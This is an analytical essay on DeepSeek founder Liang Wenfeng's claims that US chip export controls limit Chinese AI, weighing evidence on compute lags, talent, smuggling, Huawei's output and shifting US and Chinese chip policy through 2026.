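A lag that has stayed at a few months since 2023 might seem to show that chips don't matter much. It doesn't, because the leaders' compute also grows very fast. Suppose that their effective compute, meaning chips and better methods together, grows tenfold a year. The growth rate is invented, but it shows how the sum works:

- a laboratory with one-twentieth of the compute trails by log 20 ÷ log 10 = 1.3 years, or about 16 months
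- a lag of 8 months corresponds to 10^(8/12), or about 4.6 times less compute

A laboratory that keeps the same share of the leaders' compute therefore stays the same number of months behind, even as the absolute gap in chips grows. If DeepSeek has one-twentieth of the Americans' compute, as Liang told investors, it is doing about four times better than would be expected from its chips alone.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters in its data and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The same calculation gives a lag of about eight months for a ratio of five, but the growth rate it uses is invented, so the match with CAISI's figure may be a coincidence.

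Skilled researchers could explain why DeepSeek does better than expected from its chips. So could distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the small lag is weaker evidence of Chinese researchers' skill, and Chinese laboratories would fall further behind if American companies stopped the extraction. However, the committee is arguing for a policy, and "much" is imprecise. Distillation also cannot easily explain V4's new methods for handling long texts, since a model's answers do not reveal how its designers built it.

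### Where the researchers are

Liang's claim in 2024 that his team was home-grown has held up well. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers up to early 2025. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. But DeepSeek can pick the best of China's young graduates, so these figures don't show how many other laboratories could recruit a similar team at home.

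Liang's other claim, that China's graduates go abroad or stay more or less at random, looks wrong. The think tank MacroPolo, in its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), classified researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top 20 per cent in the field, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 28 per cent worked there. Among the top 2 per cent, the figures were 26 and 12. If nearly everyone working in China had also studied there:

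- top 20 per cent: 28 ÷ 47 = about 60 per cent stayed or returned
- top 2 per cent: 12 ÷ 26 = about 46 per cent stayed or returned

This agrees with Liang's guess that slightly more than half of the very best had left. But the best left more often than the very good, which random departures would not produce. Most of those who left have also stayed abroad. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. The conference data are four years old, and publications are an imperfect measure now that companies keep much of their best work secret. Still, China has a shortage of the very best researchers that a lack of chips does not obviously explain, unless they left because the chips were elsewhere.

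DeepSeek itself has lost few people. The V4 report lists 270 researchers and engineers and marks 10 of them, less than 4 per cent, as having left the team. The losses are not trivial, though, because the ten include Daya Guo, the first-named author of the R1 paper, and Haoran Wei, who led the work on DeepSeek's model for reading documents. The count also excludes people who left before working on V4.

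The company can hire for non-research roles. Its list of business and compliance staff grew from 48 names in the V4 report to 126 in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). At least six of the 126 had previously been on the research and engineering list, so the real growth was somewhat smaller.

### The companies with more chips

If chips are what limits Chinese AI companies, the ones with the most chips should be closest to their American competitors. If the limit is talent or organisation, ByteDance and Alibaba should lag about as much as DeepSeek, even though they have more chips.

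So far the companies with the most chips have not led. When V4 Pro appeared, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 overtook it in June, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity in July. All three came from companies far smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. This counts against a simple version of Liang's claim, because it suggests that how a company organises its research matters a great deal.

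This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the table of scores in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no model from ByteDance or Alibaba, and either company could have a stronger one. Second, researchers can use only some of the chips their company owns, so a big company with many customers can be as short of research compute as a startup. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American compute was perhaps ten to a hundred times greater than China's. He added that OpenAI put huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while delivering current products used up most of Qwen's compute.

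Lin, a competitor speaking in public, supports Liang's account. But both men ran laboratories that wanted more chips, and people who lead research teams rarely blame their researchers. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become chief scientist at Tencent, was more willing to do so. He told the same conference that China needed to solve its problem with chipmaking equipment, but also that it had too few people prepared to take risks on entirely new approaches. Liang made a similar point in 2024 when he spoke about confidence and imitation.

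Chips and talent may explain different gaps. Compute more convincingly explains why every Chinese laboratory trails the leading American ones, since the gap is widest on long practical tasks like those where V4-Pro's extra compute helped. It does not explain why DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have kept up with or beaten richer Chinese companies. A better test would be to give one of these teams several times more chips and see whether its lag shrinks, but no Chinese laboratory has yet published results that would show whether it does.

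## How his words were used for and against export controls

DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term as US president. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many expensive chips if a Chinese company could manage with far fewer.

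The crash made Liang's 2024 remark famous. *DeepSeek’s AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips*, a Bloomberg report from that week in Gulf News, printed it twice, as a display quotation and as the last line. The subheading said the American strategy had backfired, so many readers first saw the remark in a story that offered support to both sides of the export control debate.

### Supporters of controls who quoted him

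Supporters argue that the controls must be working, because they are meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories and the founder of the best-known laboratory says this is his problem. Allen quotes the remark in the CSIS report and adds that Liang is "under no illusions" that the controls helped DeepSeek or China. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim used it in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) to support their point that American companies can run far more experiments. CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* reports that Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, cited Liang at a House science committee hearing in 2025 as proof that the controls give the United States leverage.

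They all paraphrased him differently. So did the news agency AFP, in Daily Sabah's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' reveals holes in US chip controls* (2025), a story that leaned the other way:

| Version | What Liang supposedly called the chip ban |
|---|---|
| Waves, 2024 | DeepSeek's problem, as opposed to money |
| RAND | The company's "primary constraint" |
| CSIS | The greatest challenge for his company and for Chinese AI |
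| Fist, in CyberScoop | "the only thing holding them back" |
| AFP, in Daily Sabah | "a major hurdle" |

RAND's version of Liang's claim is fair, although Liang had compared chips only with money. Fist's version is wrong, because Liang also blamed a lack of confidence and organisation in the same interview. Allen extends the claim to all of Chinese AI, which resembles what Liang told investors in 2026, but Liang did not say this in the interview Allen quotes.

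Supporters of export controls also misused Liang's fourfold estimate. CyberScoop cited the first half of it as evidence of a chip shortage, namely that the best Chinese developers need about twice the computing power for the same result. The CSIS report gives a range of two to four times and attributes it to using the H800 instead of the H100. But Liang was estimating a gap in know-how between laboratories with the same chips, which slightly supports the case against the controls.

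Supporters of the controls explain R1's quality by saying that DeepSeek trained on chips bought before the rules tightened. According to Allen's report, Nvidia produced the A800 quickly by blowing some of the tiny electrical fuses built into the A100 for switching off faulty parts after manufacture. This slowed the chip's connection enough to meet the first rule. American officials had expected a redesign to take years. They understood the mistake by December 2022 but did not correct it until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI. Lin and Heim argue that without the delay, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than an H100.

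Allen told Bloomberg in January 2025 that R1 reflected the failure of the 2022 controls and that the success of the 2023 controls would show very soon. That success is still not clear, since CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, close to the average lag since 2023. Allen could reply, with good evidence, that the government never properly enforced the 2023 rule. He could also say that China would be ahead without the controls, though nobody can test that claim.

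### The same case without Liang

Other supporters argued for the controls without citing Liang. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 29 January 2025 calling the controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier. In the passages that Fortune (2025) quoted, he argued that democracies need better models than China has and should not give its ruling party technological advantages. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Fortune that the controls had already harmed US interests by alerting China to the importance of chips and giving suppliers a reason to avoid American components, so the United States should at least make them work.

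John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on competition with China, called for stronger controls on the day of the crash. In the statement Bloomberg quoted, he warned about DeepSeek using American technology but did not mention Liang's complaint.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, came closer to citing Liang in Senate testimony on 11 June 2026 (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He said that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms have publicly described limited access to chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. He takes these statements, along with smuggling and the Chinese government's complaints, as a sign of "a policy that is biting". He must have meant earlier statements from DeepSeek, since the minutes of Liang's investor meeting did not leak until July. Complaints from several companies are better evidence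 than one founder's, but all of these companies want more chips and so have a reason to complain.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

AFP's report described the "embargo" Liang spoke of as an obstacle that DeepSeek had overcome and perhaps benefited from. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told AFP that the chip shortage had forced the team to train more efficient models, and that R1 showed the controls could not stop other countries from developing frontier models. John Villasenor made the argument most fully in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), which does not cite Liang. He wrote that scarcity fosters innovation, and that if China eventually made its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

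The CSIS report notes that many of DeepSeek's design improvements suit chips with slow connections, such as the H800, so the controls probably influenced what the researchers worked on. It is much less clear that the controls sped up their progress. High-Flyer, a trading firm, was obsessed with efficient computing before any controls existed, and American laboratories were cutting costs too. Lin and Heim estimate that, over the long run, the compute needed for the same performance has halved every eight months.

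Greater efficiency also has to make up for the missing chips. Suppose a shortage leaves a laboratory with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, and the pressure makes its engineers get twice as much out of each:

¼ of the chips × 2 = ½ of the effective compute

The engineers have become more inventive, but the laboratory is still worse off. Allen points out that its competitors can read its papers and use the same methods on more chips. He adds that Nvidia could not meet demand, so the chips it did not sell to China went to other customers, mostly American.

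In a weaker reply from RAND, Lin and Heim say that if less compute drove better innovation, startups with little of it would lead the field. But such startups usually lack money and experienced staff too, so their failure to lead is weak evidence of how scarce chips affect a rich company like DeepSeek.

### Huawei's protected market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a different case against the controls, that they help Huawei. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He said in prepared testimony to Congress, summarised in *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026), that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in before expanding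 abroad. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, but Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said something similar. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, Xu credits American pressure for a new chip design.

Liang gave this side its best quotation in the 2026 minutes, where he told investors that replacing Nvidia would be hard if Chinese companies could buy its chips. The Taiwanese site TechNews reports that he saw a "historic window" for replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. He was speaking as a customer, and customers normally prefer the better product. An essay in American Affairs makes the same point about Chinese chipmakers, arguing that without American controls they would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

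Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created Beijing's ambition, but it does not address Liang's point that companies would not willingly have bought those chips.

But Huawei's main difficulty in 2026 was making enough chips, not finding customers. Liang also said that the software and tools around Chinese chips were fine and that production capacity was the bottleneck, according to 凤凰网科技. Other American controls limit that capacity by restricting chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the limit on Huawei's output. The equipment and memory controls therefore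 keep Huawei from supplying all the customers it gains from the ban on finished chips.

Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Liang thought that training a model of the largest American size would take 50,000 GB300s. If one GB300 counts as one B300:

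- low estimate: 62,000 ÷ 50,000 = 1.2 training clusters
- high estimate: 160,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3.2 training clusters

That is everything Huawei would make in a year, with nothing left for serving customers or running experiments. Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is also more favourable to Huawei than Feith's, which is five to eight now and perhaps 17 by 2027. Feith and the institute both favour controls and may be underestimating Huawei, but their figures would have to be off by a factor of several for Huawei to replace Nvidia soon. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire similarly rejects Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

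### What Washington allowed and Beijing refused

American policy on the weaker chips has changed repeatedly since R1. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December approved the much more powerful H200, by Feith's account. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the new policy a rule in January, replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China at half the number going to American customers. Technopolis News reports that the H200s had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

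For months almost no H200s reached China. In April the research firm Trivium China (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary had said none had been sold there. It called Beijing's refusal to let them in a "huge mistake" that protected Chinese chipmakers but hurt the companies building models. In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November hundreds of thousands were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны.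 Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

When Liang complained of an embargo in 2024, he could only have meant the American one. By 2026 the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia chips from Chinese laboratories, so lifting the American controls alone would not have ended the shortage. Beijing might have behaved differently if Washington had offered its best chips, and Feith suggests that some Chinese officials were holding out for them.

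The H200 arrangement broke down in November. Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. His interim replacement, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang has since returned, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman do not expect the old policy to resume (*No Red Flags*, 2026).

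Two days after Kress's announcement, a new American rule restricted the renting of chips abroad, a route that the 2023 rule had left open. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million. A single chip that just reaches the 2023 limit scores 4,800, so:

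12,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500 such chips, and fewer of anything faster

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, each well above that limit, so a rented cluster of that size would now exceed the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies.

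### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies have also obtained large numbers of chips illegally. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China and 33 times DeepSeek's reported 20,000 H-equivalents. In March 2026 federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia.

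Nanos and colleagues looked for smuggling in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of that gap arises because China lists the country where a product was made, while Taiwan lists the country it shipped to. But the gap also shows that goods travel through third countries, and the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is plausible for AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. They conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

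Some purchases of banned chips were apparently quite open. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of the Chinese press, includes a June report that large technology companies were increasingly buying banned B300s directly instead of through intermediaries. Liang also mentioned "non-compliant" chips to his investors.

If a third of China's compute was smuggled, the controls have restricted Chinese AI much less than the written rules suggest. That weakens any claim that China's small lag proves controls useless, because nobody has yet tested them under strict enforcement. Smuggling also doesn't disprove Liang's complaint. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast with The Information's Asia bureau chief, describes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as still having more money than compute to spend it on.

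### What his word is worth

Liang is a good witness on only one question, whether the controls hurt DeepSeek. He gained nothing in Washington by telling Waves that they did, and he gave his opponents an argument for keeping them. But a foreign ban is a comfortable explanation for a Chinese founder, and Liang gave it in answer to a question about why he wasn't raising money.

By May 2026 Liang was raising money, and investors would rather hear about a shortage of computing power, which their funds might relieve, than a shortage of talent. But he also told them that he could not spend the money on chips as fast as he wanted, which he had little reason to invent. His optimism about Huawei deserves more suspicion, because the Chinese government, which ETO's digest lists among the investors in the round, had good reason to welcome encouraging news about domestic chips.

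Analysts have so far made more use of the minutes than lawmakers have. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) treats them as proof of a bottleneck, while the debate in Congress that autumn focused on smuggling and Huang's conduct. Supporters and opponents of export controls could both quote the minutes, which contain Liang's complaint about compute and his admission that the ban helps Huawei.

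Liang's experience as a buyer can't show whether the harm will outlast domestic substitution. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
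| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement combined with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same gap as a lenient policy combined with slow growth. The gap therefore depends as much on Chinese factories as on American rules, and if Huang is right that controls speed up those factories, the two can't be considered separately.

Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement over whether the controls are worthwhile to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the first country to automate this fully gains a decisive lead, even a temporary advantage in chips could be worth a great deal of lost revenue. If the effects arrive gradually, the lost sales and a stronger Huawei matter more. Allen, who wants the controls tightened, told the House hearing in 2025 that the United States was bearing all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and getting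 only a fraction of the benefit.
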